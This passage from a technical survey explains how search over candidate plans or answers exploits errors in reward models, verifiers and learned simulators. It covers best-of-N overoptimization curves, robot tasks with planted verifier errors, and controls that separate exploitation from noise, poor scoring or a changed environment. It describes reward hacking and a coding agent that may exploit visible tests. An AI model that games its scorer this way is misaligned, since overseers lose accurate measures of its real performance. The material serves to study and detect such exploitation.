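A search can also optimize harder without considering more candidates. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied a planner that scores 256 plans and carries out a weighted average of them. A temperature setting determines how strongly the weights favour high scores. Sharper weights lowered a simulated runner's true return from 480 to 262 when the scorer was trained on people's preferences between pairs of clips, but raised it from 884 to 980 when the scorer was perfect. All four results used 256 plans, so a plot of them needs temperature on its horizontal axis.

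### Early curves for language models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published one of the first such curves for language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these solutions to predict whether a solution reaches the correct final answer. On the test problems, the system generated N solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

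The solve rate rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. They used 100 solutions in most experiments because that captured most of the benefit. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer improved results further. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. Their curve shows only achieved success, so calculating the success gap would also require the verifier's probabilities for the chosen solutions.

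Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted both predicted and achieved scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of thousands of answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the large model had labelled. In best-of-N selection, a small model picked the answer it scored highest out of N, and the large model then scored that answer. As N grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

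The gold reward, measured relative to N = 1, followed a simple formula:

$$G(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the answers from those the agent would normally give. $\alpha$ sets the initial rise and $\beta$ the later decline, so the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Because $d$ grows slowly, from 1.1 at N = 8 to 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 3.2 at N = 60,000, a curve measured at modest N covers much of the range. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a search up to 60,000. They found no equally good formula for the small model's scores, so the fit forecasts achieved reward but not the gap.

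$d$ cannot be used to compare different kinds of search. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-N selection did, both before and after the peak. Within one kind of search, the formula seems to apply in other settings. Bakshi and Bose found that it fitted their robot planners fairly well, with coefficients that differed by task. Performance rose and then fell for two simulated walkers, fell from the start on a drawer-opening task, and rose over the whole range on a window-opening task.

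More training data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and found that the highest gold reward on each curve grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, plus a constant. Five hundred times as many comparisons increase $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. (A fit with $\ln M$ was nearly as good in most of their tests.)

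In both studies, the ground truth is itself a reward model. The curves therefore show how a search exploits one model's errors as measured against another model, and people might disagree with both models.

### Sixty robot tasks with planted errors

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into the verifier, whereas the experiments above did not control what the verifier got wrong. Their agent is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Its 60 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, came with rules for grasping objects and for keeping clear of obstacles and simulated human hands.

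At each decision, the model proposes N short sequences of movements. The verifier simulates each for five control steps and scores it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, and the model then proposes new ones, up to 40 times per episode. Khattar and colleagues ran ten episodes per task and condition at N = 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75.

The verifier uses the same physics simulator as the tasks, but with one of three errors: random errors of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responds too weakly to commands, or an arm that responds too strongly. A fourth verifier has no error. Since only the scoring changes, a difference between the faulty verifiers and the error-free one comes from the planted error or from chance. The drawback is that the ground truth is also a simulator, not a physical robot, and the errors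 of a learned simulator may differ from these.

Khattar and colleagues define $P_N$ as the average score that the faulty simulator gives the chosen movements and $G_N$ as the average score that the clean simulator gives the same movements. Both scores cover only the next five steps. They measure the robot's success separately as safe completion, which means reaching the goal without breaking any rule.

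| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position errors | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Three faulty verifiers, pooled | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Search still helped on average when the scoring was faulty. It raised safe completion by 3.2 points out of a possible 6.0, but achieved only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. With position errors, the chosen movements at N = 75 had an average predicted score of 0.190 but a clean score of only 0.020.

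Some groups of tasks did get worse. On five human-safety tasks where the simulated arm was too strong, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Achieved success fell here, but so did $P_N$, probably because the robot reached different situations. A group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with position errors fits the definition better. Between N = 30 and N = 75, its predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while its clean score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion fell from 32% to 20%.

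To see how a larger search leads to unsafe choices, Khattar and colleagues reused saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, with position errors and all 75 candidates on record. They applied a new selection rule to the first N candidates in each decision, discarding those the verifier predicted to be unsafe and choosing the one with the most progress among the rest. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. The verifier had predicted all of these movements to be safe, so a stricter filter on its predictions would not have caught them.

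The increase overstates the effect somewhat. At N = 5, the rule found no candidate that looked safe in 268 decisions, and the count excludes these. At N = 75 it always found one, so some of the 66 additional unsafe choices may come from decisions that the smaller count excludes. Even at N = 75, only about one decision in a hundred led to an unsafe choice, but an episode can have up to 40 decisions, so the risk per episode is higher.

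Softer selection, in which the robot picks at random but favours high scores, helped somewhat. With the best setting for each error, safe completion at N = 75 rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with position errors. The first two results exceed the 49.8% that the perfect verifier reached with hard selection, which suggests that the five-step score does not fully predict whether the robot finishes a task, even when the simulator is accurate. The best setting differed between errors, and because Khattar and colleagues compared the settings on the same episodes, the results for the best ones are probably slightly too high.

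Reweighting safety and progress raised safe completion to 86% at N = 75 in the human-safety group. But across 57 tasks with an arm simulated as too weak, it lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8%.

### Curves from selected tasks

Khattar and colleagues state that they chose the groups with the steepest declines after seeing the results. Part of the decline will be luck, because picking the worst of many noisy curves has the same effect as picking the highest of many noisy scores. In one of their examples, a task of handing over a can of soda, success fell from five episodes in ten at N = 5 to one in ten at N = 75.

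Sixty tasks and three kinds of error give 180 such comparisons. Suppose the robot's true success rate were 50% in all of them at both budgets. With ten episodes at each budget, chance alone would produce a fall of 40 points or more in 6% of the comparisons, or about ten. The number of false alarms should be lower than that, because the robot almost always or almost never succeeds at many of the tasks, and its measured success rate on those varies less by chance. Still, a single steep curve from this set is only weak evidence of a real fall in success.

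The decline in the human-safety group held up better when more episodes were run. With 18 episodes per task instead of ten, safe completion still fell as the search grew, from 77% to 64%, while the perfect verifier stayed above 80%. If the 18 include the original ten, as the description suggests, the rate in the added episodes alone fell from about 70% to 58%, which is as large a fall as before, though both rates are lower. The obstacle-avoidance group with an arm simulated as too strong had originally fallen from 34% to 14% between N = 30 and N = 50, but this pattern weakened with more episodes.

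Selection can also distort a curve in the other direction. A developer who reports only the tasks on which search helped will show a $G_N$ that keeps rising. An average over all tasks avoids both distortions, but it can look flat when half the tasks improve and half get worse. It is best to plot the average first, then add subgroups that the evaluator either named in advance or found in one half of the runs and measured again in the other. Bakshi and Bose report both the tasks that harder search hurt and their window-opening task, where it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

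### Checking the top-ranked candidates for an early warning

Measuring a full curve requires many real trials. Since a large search selects from a small fraction of top-scoring candidates, it may be enough to check how often those candidates succeed. Gui and colleagues measure this with tail excess, the average success of the top-ranked candidates minus the average success of all candidates. If it is negative, the top-ranked candidates succeed less often than ones picked at random, and a search that reaches them does worse than no search.

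A test of the idea used public data with 32 answers to each prompt from four language models. The prompts came from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of benchmark and reward model. The tail was the four highest-scoring of the 32 answers, the region that matters most for a search with N = 8.

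Tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on the programming benchmark. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32 (interval 1.8 to 10.0). With three other reward models, the share was below its single-candidate level from N = 2 on, and by N = 32 it had fallen 8 to 17 points. The top-scoring incorrect programs tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to be valid code with a documented function.

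To test whether tail excess works as a warning, Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half. If tail excess was negative in one half, they used that half to choose a cap on N, then measured in the other half whether the cap helped. Each half took both roles, giving 130 tests, and a cap clearly helped in nine of them. When one of these nine was paired at random with one of the other tests, tail excess indicated a higher risk for the test where the cap clearly helped 98% of the time.

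However, rank accuracy, a more ordinary measure of how often a reward model puts the better of two answers first, did almost as well as tail excess. It scored 97%, and the data cannot distinguish the two measures. The spread of the top scores, which requires no real outcomes, scored 36%, worse than guessing. In the six combinations with negative tail excess, the cap raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 points compared with always using N = 32, and softer selection achieved the same gain. The advantage of tail excess is that it shows which budgets are at risk.

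The warning applies only to the agent whose candidates the evaluator checked. Eurus had a tail excess of plus 13 points on programs written by Llama 3 8B and minus 13 points on programs written by Claude 3 Haiku.

A scorer's rank accuracy can be very misleading if it is measured on data other than the candidates that the search chooses from. Bakshi and Bose trained one scorer on 300 comparisons of drawer-opening clips that one of them had labelled. It ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly, but when the planner searched extensively for plans that it scored highly, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The simple policy that the planner started from opened the drawer in all ten of its runs. Another scorer, trained on 500 artificial labels, ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. The held-out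 pairs came from recorded behaviour, and the planner proposed movements unlike any in the recordings. Gui and colleagues measured rank accuracy on the answers that the search chose from, which may be why it worked so well for them.

Bakshi and Bose therefore compare 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return, and limit the search according to how often the scorer ranks each pair the same way. With this limit, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs on each of two tasks where hard search had often failed. Its return was still 6% to 14% lower than that of the simple policy without any search, so searching was not worthwhile even with the limit.

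Checks of this kind can't be relied on for search budgets larger than the number of candidates they examined. For example, an overrated candidate that turns up once in a thousand draws is missing from 97% of sets of 32.

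## How can exploitation be told apart from other causes of a gap?

Exploitation is only one possible reason for predicted success to rise when achieved success does not. The simulator may overestimate every plan's chance of success, the scores may be noisy, the scoring rule may reward the wrong thing, or the environment may have changed since the simulator was trained. These problems need different remedies. An evaluator can separate them by changing one part of the system at a time and measuring the gap again.

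### Subtracting the gap at N = 1

Suppose the agent drafts a single plan for each trip, and the simulator predicts that 62% of trips will succeed, but 54% do. When the agent picks the best of 16 plans instead, the simulator predicts that 91% will succeed, but 60% do. The gap grows from 8 points to 31, so the search-induced gap is 23 points.

The subtraction removes errors that affect all plans alike, such as the charge missing from every Lisbon total, and leaves in those that affect few plans but attract the search, such as the closed guesthouse. The correction is not exact, because predicted success cannot exceed 100%. A simulator that overrates ordinary plans by 8 points may overrate nearly perfect ones by only 4, and subtracting 8 would then make the search-induced gap 4 points too small. The agent must also carry out its single plan whatever the score. Hu and Tang calculate the bias that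 arises when even a single candidate is kept only if it scores well. Suppose a change to an agent lowers its success rate by 2 points, and the measurement has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. If a developer keeps the change only when it seems to help, the measured effect in those cases is about 3 points too high on average.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) recommends measuring a baseline of this kind before any training starts, by running a trusted controller in the learned simulator and comparing the result with physics. This comparison was better than prediction error eight steps ahead at ranking 19 fine-tuned simulators by the quality of the controllers trained in them. However, it cannot reveal errors in situations that the trusted controller never reaches, and a search may well reach those situations.

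### Scoring the winner again

Part of the 23 points may be luck in the simulator's random draws. To measure this, the evaluator simulates each winning plan again with fresh random draws, without letting the new scores change which plan wins. If the winners now average 78%, the gap of 31 points splits up as follows:

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky scores | 91 − 78 | 13 |
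| Overrating of plans in general | 62 − 54 | 8 |
| Extra overrating of the selected plans | (78 − 60) − 8 | 10 |

More rehearsals per plan would reduce the 13 points, but only a better simulator would reduce the 10.

If noise is the only problem, the overstatement should grow with N as the expected maximum $\kappa_N$ does. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) contains a simulation that fits this closely. When the same data was used to pick the best candidate and to report its score, the reported score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with fifty. That is a 2.7-fold increase, the same as from $\kappa_3$ to $\kappa_{50}$. Reporting the score on separate data kept the error within 0.4 points.

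The drop can be larger if candidates also have to pass an acceptance test. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) studies automatic editing of an agent's harness, the instructions and tools around its language model. Three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the system selected them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again, an average drop of 0.030. Each round had two candidates, and given the noise in that study, picking the better of two explains a drop of at most about 0.013. Requiring an edit to appear better than the current version probably explains part of the rest, as in Hu and Tang's example.

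A lower score on fresh data is hard to interpret unless some unselected candidates are rescored on it too. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for reward settings that help an agent learn small puzzle games. One search method moved towards settings that had scored well, the other drew settings at random, and each tried 120. On fresh random seeds, the scores of the first method's three finalists all fell, by 0.096 to 0.179 on a 0-to-1 scale, while those of the second method's three finalists all rose, by 0.022 to 0.108. Selection noise should have lowered both groups' scores, since each group was the best three of 120. But the groups ran on different seeds, and one set of seeds may have been easier. Running some unselected settings on both sets would have measured the difference.

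Comparing selection on used and unused data can also show that a supposed case of exploitation is something else. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built agents that enter machine-learning competitions. Earlier agents of this kind did worse when they searched for longer, and researchers suspected overfitting, meaning that the agents selected solutions that suited peculiarities of the validation data. The team reproduced the problem with agents that computed their own validation scores. These agents' average percentile rank fell from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. When the team scored every solution on fixed data with hidden labels, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

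Choosing the final solution on data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on unused data, which is evidence against overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the decline. But their new procedure also stopped agents from doing the scoring, so it removed scoring bugs along with the noise. In one case, a bug in an agent's evaluation code produced a perfect score on any split of the data, so a different evaluator would have exposed the error where fresh data would not.

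### Replacing the simulator with a perfect one

A planner can also fail because its scoring rule is poor. Scoring plans by distance to a target can mislead a robot planner even when every prediction is right, because an arm may have to move away from an object before grasping it. To test for this, the evaluator replaces the learned simulator with an exact copy of the environment and keeps the scoring rule and the search the same. Any failures that remain cannot come from prediction errors.

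*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar) reports such a test on 16 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 20 episodes each. At every step, the planner tried out five-step plans in the real simulator and chose the one that came closest to a target on an expert's route. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but in only 41% when the target was twenty steps ahead. With the learned simulator, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps. The planner did almost as badly without prediction errors, so it was not failing because it exploited them. It failed because a five-step plan could not reach the target, and the distance left after five steps was a poor guide to which plan would lead there.

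The two runs in this comparison used different scoring rules, so the closeness of 41% and 40% may be partly coincidental. The run with the real simulator measured the distance between true positions, while the run with the learned simulator compared image features. A second experiment kept the learned simulator and its scoring rule and changed only the length of the plans. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, success rose from 17% with five-step plans to 37% with twenty-step plans, or to 29% when the total amount of simulation stayed the same. Exploitation would not explain this improvement, because longer predictions give a planner more errors to exploit.

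You, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, trying all four combinations of two scoring rules and two simulators. The old rule uses the straight-line distance between the learned representations of two images. The new rule uses the length of the shortest path between them through representations of training images. The table gives success rates over 100 start-goal pairs for three of the nine settings.

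| Task (steps to goal) | Old rule, learned simulator | Old rule, perfect simulator | New rule, learned simulator | New rule, perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (75) | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube (100) | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT (50) | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |

In TwoRoom, a point has to move from one room to another through a doorway. The old rule gives good scores to some places far from the goal, and the agent gets stuck there. A perfect simulator does not help, while the new rule solves nearly every case. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, both the simulator and the old rule are faulty. The perfect simulator alone adds 7 points and the new rule alone adds 19, but together they add 43. An evaluator who replaced only the simulator would have concluded that prediction errors hardly mattered.

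The test can also be run without a new search. Jia and colleagues took plans they had already executed on Meta-World and applied the same scoring rule to the predicted and real outcomes. They used short tasks whose goals a plan could reach. A successful plan scored better than a failed one 94% of the time on real outcomes, but only 54% of the time on predicted outcomes, which is little better than chance. When both plans came from the same task, the figures were 98% and 25%, so the failed plan usually had the better predicted score. The scoring rule was therefore sound, and errors in the predictions led to bad choices of plan, as in exploitation.

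The evaluator can also replace the learned model with an exact simulator for only part of the planner's work. In the Push-T experiments in *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026), the selected plans were predicted to move the block 10.9 pixels closer to its target but moved it only 1.2 pixels closer. The learned model both proposed plans and scored them, so either step could have limited the agent's performance. When Pandya kept the learned proposals but scored them with the exact simulator, the share of the target that the block covered rose by 12.2 percentage points, with a gain in all 15 training runs. Using the exact simulator only for the proposals made no detectable difference. Khattar and colleagues used their error-free verifier for the same purpose in their robot experiments, to separate the effect of the planted errors, including the missed unsafe movements, from the limits of the task.

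### Scoring a known solution

A planner can fail because it never tries a good plan. To check for this, the evaluator can have the model score a plan that is known to work. If that plan scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it. If a failed plan scores as well or better, the error is in the scoring.

Jia and colleagues applied this test to 34 failures on PushT, and in 29 of them the known solution had the better score. A search four times as large then solved 70 of 96 tasks instead of 62. On Meta-World, all 67 failures pointed to the scoring. The larger search found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved went from 45 to 43. (With a second world model it went from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

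To check that the simulator was responsible rather than the tasks, they kept using PushT but stored the model's weights less precisely. With six bits per weight, the share of failures that seemed to come from the scoring rose from 22% to 80%.

### Choosing at random

A change in the environment can lower the success rate of plans whether or not a search selected them. Suppose the booking site in the earlier example introduces an identity check that is missing from the simulator, and the success rate of the selected plans falls from 60% to 45%. In the same week, the evaluator carries out one plan drawn at random from each set of 16. If the success rate of the random plans falls from 54% to 39%, the identity check has affected all plans equally and explains the whole drop. If it stays at 54%, the check mostly affects the kind of plan that the search tends to select, and the search is now exploiting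 the outdated simulator. The random plans have to come from the same sets as the selected plans and run under the same conditions, or other differences will affect the comparison.

Comparison with random selection also tests whether the scores improve the choice. Jia and colleagues gave their model 30 recorded action sequences for each of 168 Meta-World tasks. In 95% of the tasks, at least one sequence would have worked. The model chose a successful one in 50% of the tasks, while a random choice succeeded in 45%. When the researchers applied the same scoring rule to real outcomes, the choice succeeded in 80%. In a simulated kitchen with 49 tasks, the model's choice succeeded in 52% and a random choice in 56%. The scores clearly helped little in the kitchen, but the difference is too small to show that they made the choices worse.

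Without this control, a result that looks like exploitation can have another cause. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, looked for programs that alter training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them, so that a network learns to classify images better. A brute-force search tried 6,000 random combinations of standard operations, and language models wrote 10 or 270 programs. Each program's selection score was the accuracy of a network trained with it for one pass through the training data. The researchers then retrained networks for 20 passes with the ten best programs from each strategy.

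In tests with a ResNet network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the brute-force search had the highest average selection score of the five strategies for generating candidates but the lowest average accuracy after retraining. Its best program reached 81%, compared with 89% for the best program from a language model. Shrestha and colleagues argue that picking the top few of thousands of noisy scores favours programs whose scores are too high. But the language models may simply have written better programs.

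They describe a control that would separate the two explanations, but did not run it. It consists of drawing programs at random from the 6,000, without using the selection score, and retraining networks with them for 20 passes. If the random programs did better than the ten with the highest scores, selection itself would have made the results worse. If both groups did equally badly, the score would have been useless and the brute-force programs worse to begin with. If the random programs did even worse, the score would have helped, but not enough to make up for a poor set of candidates. Retraining one network took about 14 minutes, so ten random programs would have taken less than two and a half hours on one graphics card.

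The existing results give only hints. Among the 43 retrained programs, the correlation between selection score and final accuracy was −0.02, which fits a useless score better than a harmful one. But this figure mixes programs from all five strategies, and all the final accuracies come from a single random seed. Luck is probably not the main problem, because most of what the score measures is repeatable. Across all 6,000 programs, the scores from ResNet had a correlation of 0.85 with scores from a different network. One likely systematic error is that a single pass underrates strong alterations, because they slow down early learning.

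Coding agents raise a similar question, since a program that fails hidden tests may have exploited the visible ones or may just be wrong.

### Causes and controls

Several causes can act at once, as on Cube, so one positive result does not rule out the others.

| Cause | Signature in $P_N$ and $G_N$ | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator overrates all plans | Gap already present at N = 1 and roughly constant as N grows | Carry out unselected plans and subtract their gap |
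| Random scoring noise | $P_N$ rises faster than $G_N$; the winner's score drops when measured again | Score winners and some unselected candidates on the same fresh items or seeds |
| Poor scoring rule | $G_N$ stays low although the predicted outcomes come true | Use a perfect simulator with the same scoring rule and search |
| Search misses good plans | $P_N$ and $G_N$ are both low, and both rise with more search | Score a known solution and compare it with the candidates tried |
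| Poor set of candidates | $G_N$ is low at every N, including N = 1 | Carry out a random subset of each candidate set |
| Changed environment | $G_N$ falls at every N, including N = 1, while $P_N$ stays the same | Carry out randomly chosen candidates at the same time as the selected ones |
| Exploitation of systematic errors | $P_N$ rises while $G_N$ lags, levels off or falls; the gap remains after fresh scoring | Use a perfect simulator, which should close the gap, and compare the selected candidates with random ones from the same set |

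## How often do plans that succeed in a learned simulator succeed in reality?

In text games with fixed rules, an agent's actions usually succeed about as often in the simulator as when researchers replay them in the real environment. In a board game where six other players move at the same time, at most about half of the plans that worked in the simulator worked on replay. Most of these tests involve no search, so they measure the gap between simulated and real success at N = 1. Using a simulator to look ahead has helped agents on a mock shopping site but often not elsewhere.

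### The consistency ratio

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate four text environments over many steps. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, ScienceWorld of school science experiments and TextWorld of small adventure games. WebShop is a mock online shop where the agent must buy a product matching a description. They trained the models on runs by GPT-4o, with 40,000 from each of the first three environments and 70,000 from WebShop. They then ran the replay test with seven agents, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.

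The consistency ratio compares the replay with what the same agent achieves without a simulator:

$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate on replay}}{\text{success rate when acting in the real environment}}.$$

For a simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. A second simulator, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had similar ratios in the three text games and a ratio of 0.76 in WebShop. WebShop is harder to simulate because every search returns a different list of products, which the simulator has to invent. When the simulation started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. For the Lisbon trip, this would mean running the actual flight search and simulating only the steps after it.

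The ratio leaves out predicted success, so it can't replace the success gap. In WebShop, the agents succeeded in 22% of tasks inside the simulator and 20% on replay, a gap of 2 points. The ratio was low because they succeeded in 30% of tasks when they used the shop itself. The simulator led them to worse purchases without making those purchases look much better than they were. TextWorld had a high ratio but a larger gap. GPT-4o-mini solved every task in the simulator, but only 69% of its runs succeeded on replay.

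Similar average success rates can also hide differences in which tasks an agent solves. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the share of an agent's real successes that it repeats on replay. On 200 WebShop tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 29 when it acted in the shop and 24 on replay, a consistency ratio of 0.83. It solved only 10 tasks both ways, so the task-by-task ratio was 0.34.

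### What a high ratio can miss

In these tests, each agent made only one attempt per task. A simulator can do well under such conditions and still contain rare errors that a search would exploit, as in Wahi's example. If 2% of an agent's plans fail in reality but get the simulator's highest scores, an agent that drafts a single plan will draft one of these in 2% of tasks, while an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 50 plans will pick one in 64% of tasks.

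The results for weaker agents are a reason to take this possibility seriously. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of only 0.70 in ScienceWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute these low ratios to the agent taking actions unlike those in the training data, which came from a stronger agent. A wide search also tries unusual actions, even with a strong agent.

More varied training data helps, but it can change the direction of the error. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, the researchers replaced 4,000 runs by GPT-4o with 1,000 runs by each of four agents, then tested the simulator with four other agents. The average ratio improved from 0.83 to 0.91. Success on replay hardly changed, at 33% and 34%, but success inside the simulator rose from 26% to 43%, so the simulator went from underestimating these agents by 7 points to overestimating them by 10.

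### Plans for a game with six other players

In all four of these environments, nothing happens unless the agent acts. Ni and colleagues studied Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. All players write their orders in secret and the orders take effect at the same time, so the next board position depends on six sets of orders that the agent cannot see when it chooses its own.

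The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples to predict the next board. They also prompted two larger models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, without further training. Each model made predictions both with every player's orders and with only the agent's.

Qwen3-8B predicted the whole board correctly 65% of the time when it had all the orders and 21% when it had only the agent's. In movement phases, where players compete for territory, the figures were 31% and 2%. Training a smaller model on 320,000 examples raised its accuracy in movement phases from 24% to 77% when it had all the orders, but only from 1.6% to 1.9% when it had just the agent's. With only the agent's orders, no tested model exceeded 2% in movement phases, even when given up to ten earlier phases of the game. In games where players could negotiate, access to the agent's messages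 did not help a fine-tuned model either.

In the replay test, the agent started from 500 different boards and succeeded if it held at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. The agent and its opponents all used DipNet, the fixed program trained to imitate human players. The agent succeeded in 65% of games played in the rules engine. It then played inside each model, and the researchers replayed its orders in the engine, where the opponents responded to the actual board.

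| Simulator | Other players' orders | Success in simulator | Success on replay | Success gap (points) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Known | 55.8% | 50.8% | 5.0 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | Known | 55.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Known | 18.2% | 34.2% | −16.0 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Known | 41.0% | 41.4% | −0.4 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unknown | 82.8% | 41.2% | 41.6 | 0.63 |
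| Qwen3-8B | Unknown | 82.8% | 42.2% | 40.6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Unknown | 61.0% | 38.0% | 23.0 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Unknown | 83.6% | 39.8% | 43.8 | 0.61 |

DipNet always chose the same orders on the same board, and the rules leave nothing to chance. A perfect simulator would therefore have given 65% in every cell of the two success columns. With Qwen3-1.7B and unknown orders, at most half of the plans that succeeded in the simulator can have succeeded on replay, since the rates were 83% and 41%. The ratio of 0.63 is close to the WebShop average of 0.67, but the success gap is 42 points instead of 2. (GPT-6-Luna's negative gap has a simple cause: it often produced an invalid board before the end of the game, which counted as a failure.)

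None of the 42 points comes from search, because the agent never compared several plans. A likely cause is that the simulated opponents put up too little resistance. In movement phases, no model given only the agent's orders predicted the board better than a simple rule that carried out those orders and left all other units where they were. When other units stay still, attacks succeed and nobody attacks back. The gap also appeared with another agent, a version of DipNet trained with reinforcement learning, which succeeded in 85% of games inside Qwen3-1.7B and 46% on replay.

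### How search exploits other people's unknown choices

Ni and colleagues then added a search. In every movement phase, the agent drafted up to ten sets of orders, consisting of DipNet's first choice and random variations on it. The simulator predicted the board after each set. The agent chose the set whose predicted board gave it the most supply centres, with a small bonus for each surviving unit. This test used 200 starting boards and the Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 examples.

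When the simulator received the opponents' actual orders, the agent gained more centres with more candidates. With ten candidates, it did almost as well as in the perfect-simulator control, where the rules engine scored the candidates. When the simulator received only the agent's orders, more candidates barely helped. In runs with up to 32 candidates, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept growing, but the gain in the engine did not. The candidates and the search were the same in both conditions, so the missing information about the opponents must explain the difference.

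To see why this information matters so much, write $a$ for the agent's orders, $b$ for everyone else's and $o$ for the next board. For a given history of the game, the probability of each possible board is

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(o \mid a, b).$$

The other players write their orders without seeing the agent's, so $P(b)$ is the same for every candidate. A good simulator would consider many possible $b$ and weight them by their probability. The simulators in this experiment instead output a single board, which amounts to assuming one particular $b$, possibly a different one for each candidate.

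Suppose the agent considers ten attacks, each of which works only if a certain neighbour moves away, and each neighbour does so 30% of the time. The simulator gets this frequency right but draws a new sample of the neighbours' orders for each attack. If the agent considers only one attack, predicted and achieved success are both 30%. If it considers all ten, at least one attack appears to work 97% of the time. The agent picks such an attack, which works only 30% of the time. The search-induced gap is 67 points, even though the simulator has no bias towards success.

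In a further experiment, the researchers found the kind of errors this explanation requires. They changed the agent's orders and compared the predicted effect with the actual one. When the change did not affect the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board 60% of the time. This rate fell to 29% when the model had the other players' orders.

The GPT-6 models did not improve in the same way, partly because their predictions were inconsistent. When the researchers repeated 17 prompts that included all the orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time for only three of them. An agent that uses such a model to compare candidates may choose one because its prediction happened to be favorable on that run.

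Ni and colleagues recommend evaluating each candidate against a range of possible orders from opponents. In the example with ten attacks, averaging over 25 imagined sets of orders per attack would lower the winner's predicted success from 97% to about 44%, and averaging over 100 would lower it to about 37%. Like repeated rehearsals, averaging reduces the error that comes from which orders happen to be sampled, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate of how often a neighbour moves away. Even DipNet, which learned from far more games than the Qwen3 models, predicted only 46% of the orders that human players gave to their units.

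The unknown actions matter more when they have more influence on the outcome. On the betting market Polymarket, knowing the other traders' orders raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy at predicting the direction of the price by about 22 points when the agent did nothing, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order. The Lisbon trip probably lies in between, because most of a booking depends on the traveller's own choices, but another guest may take the last room.

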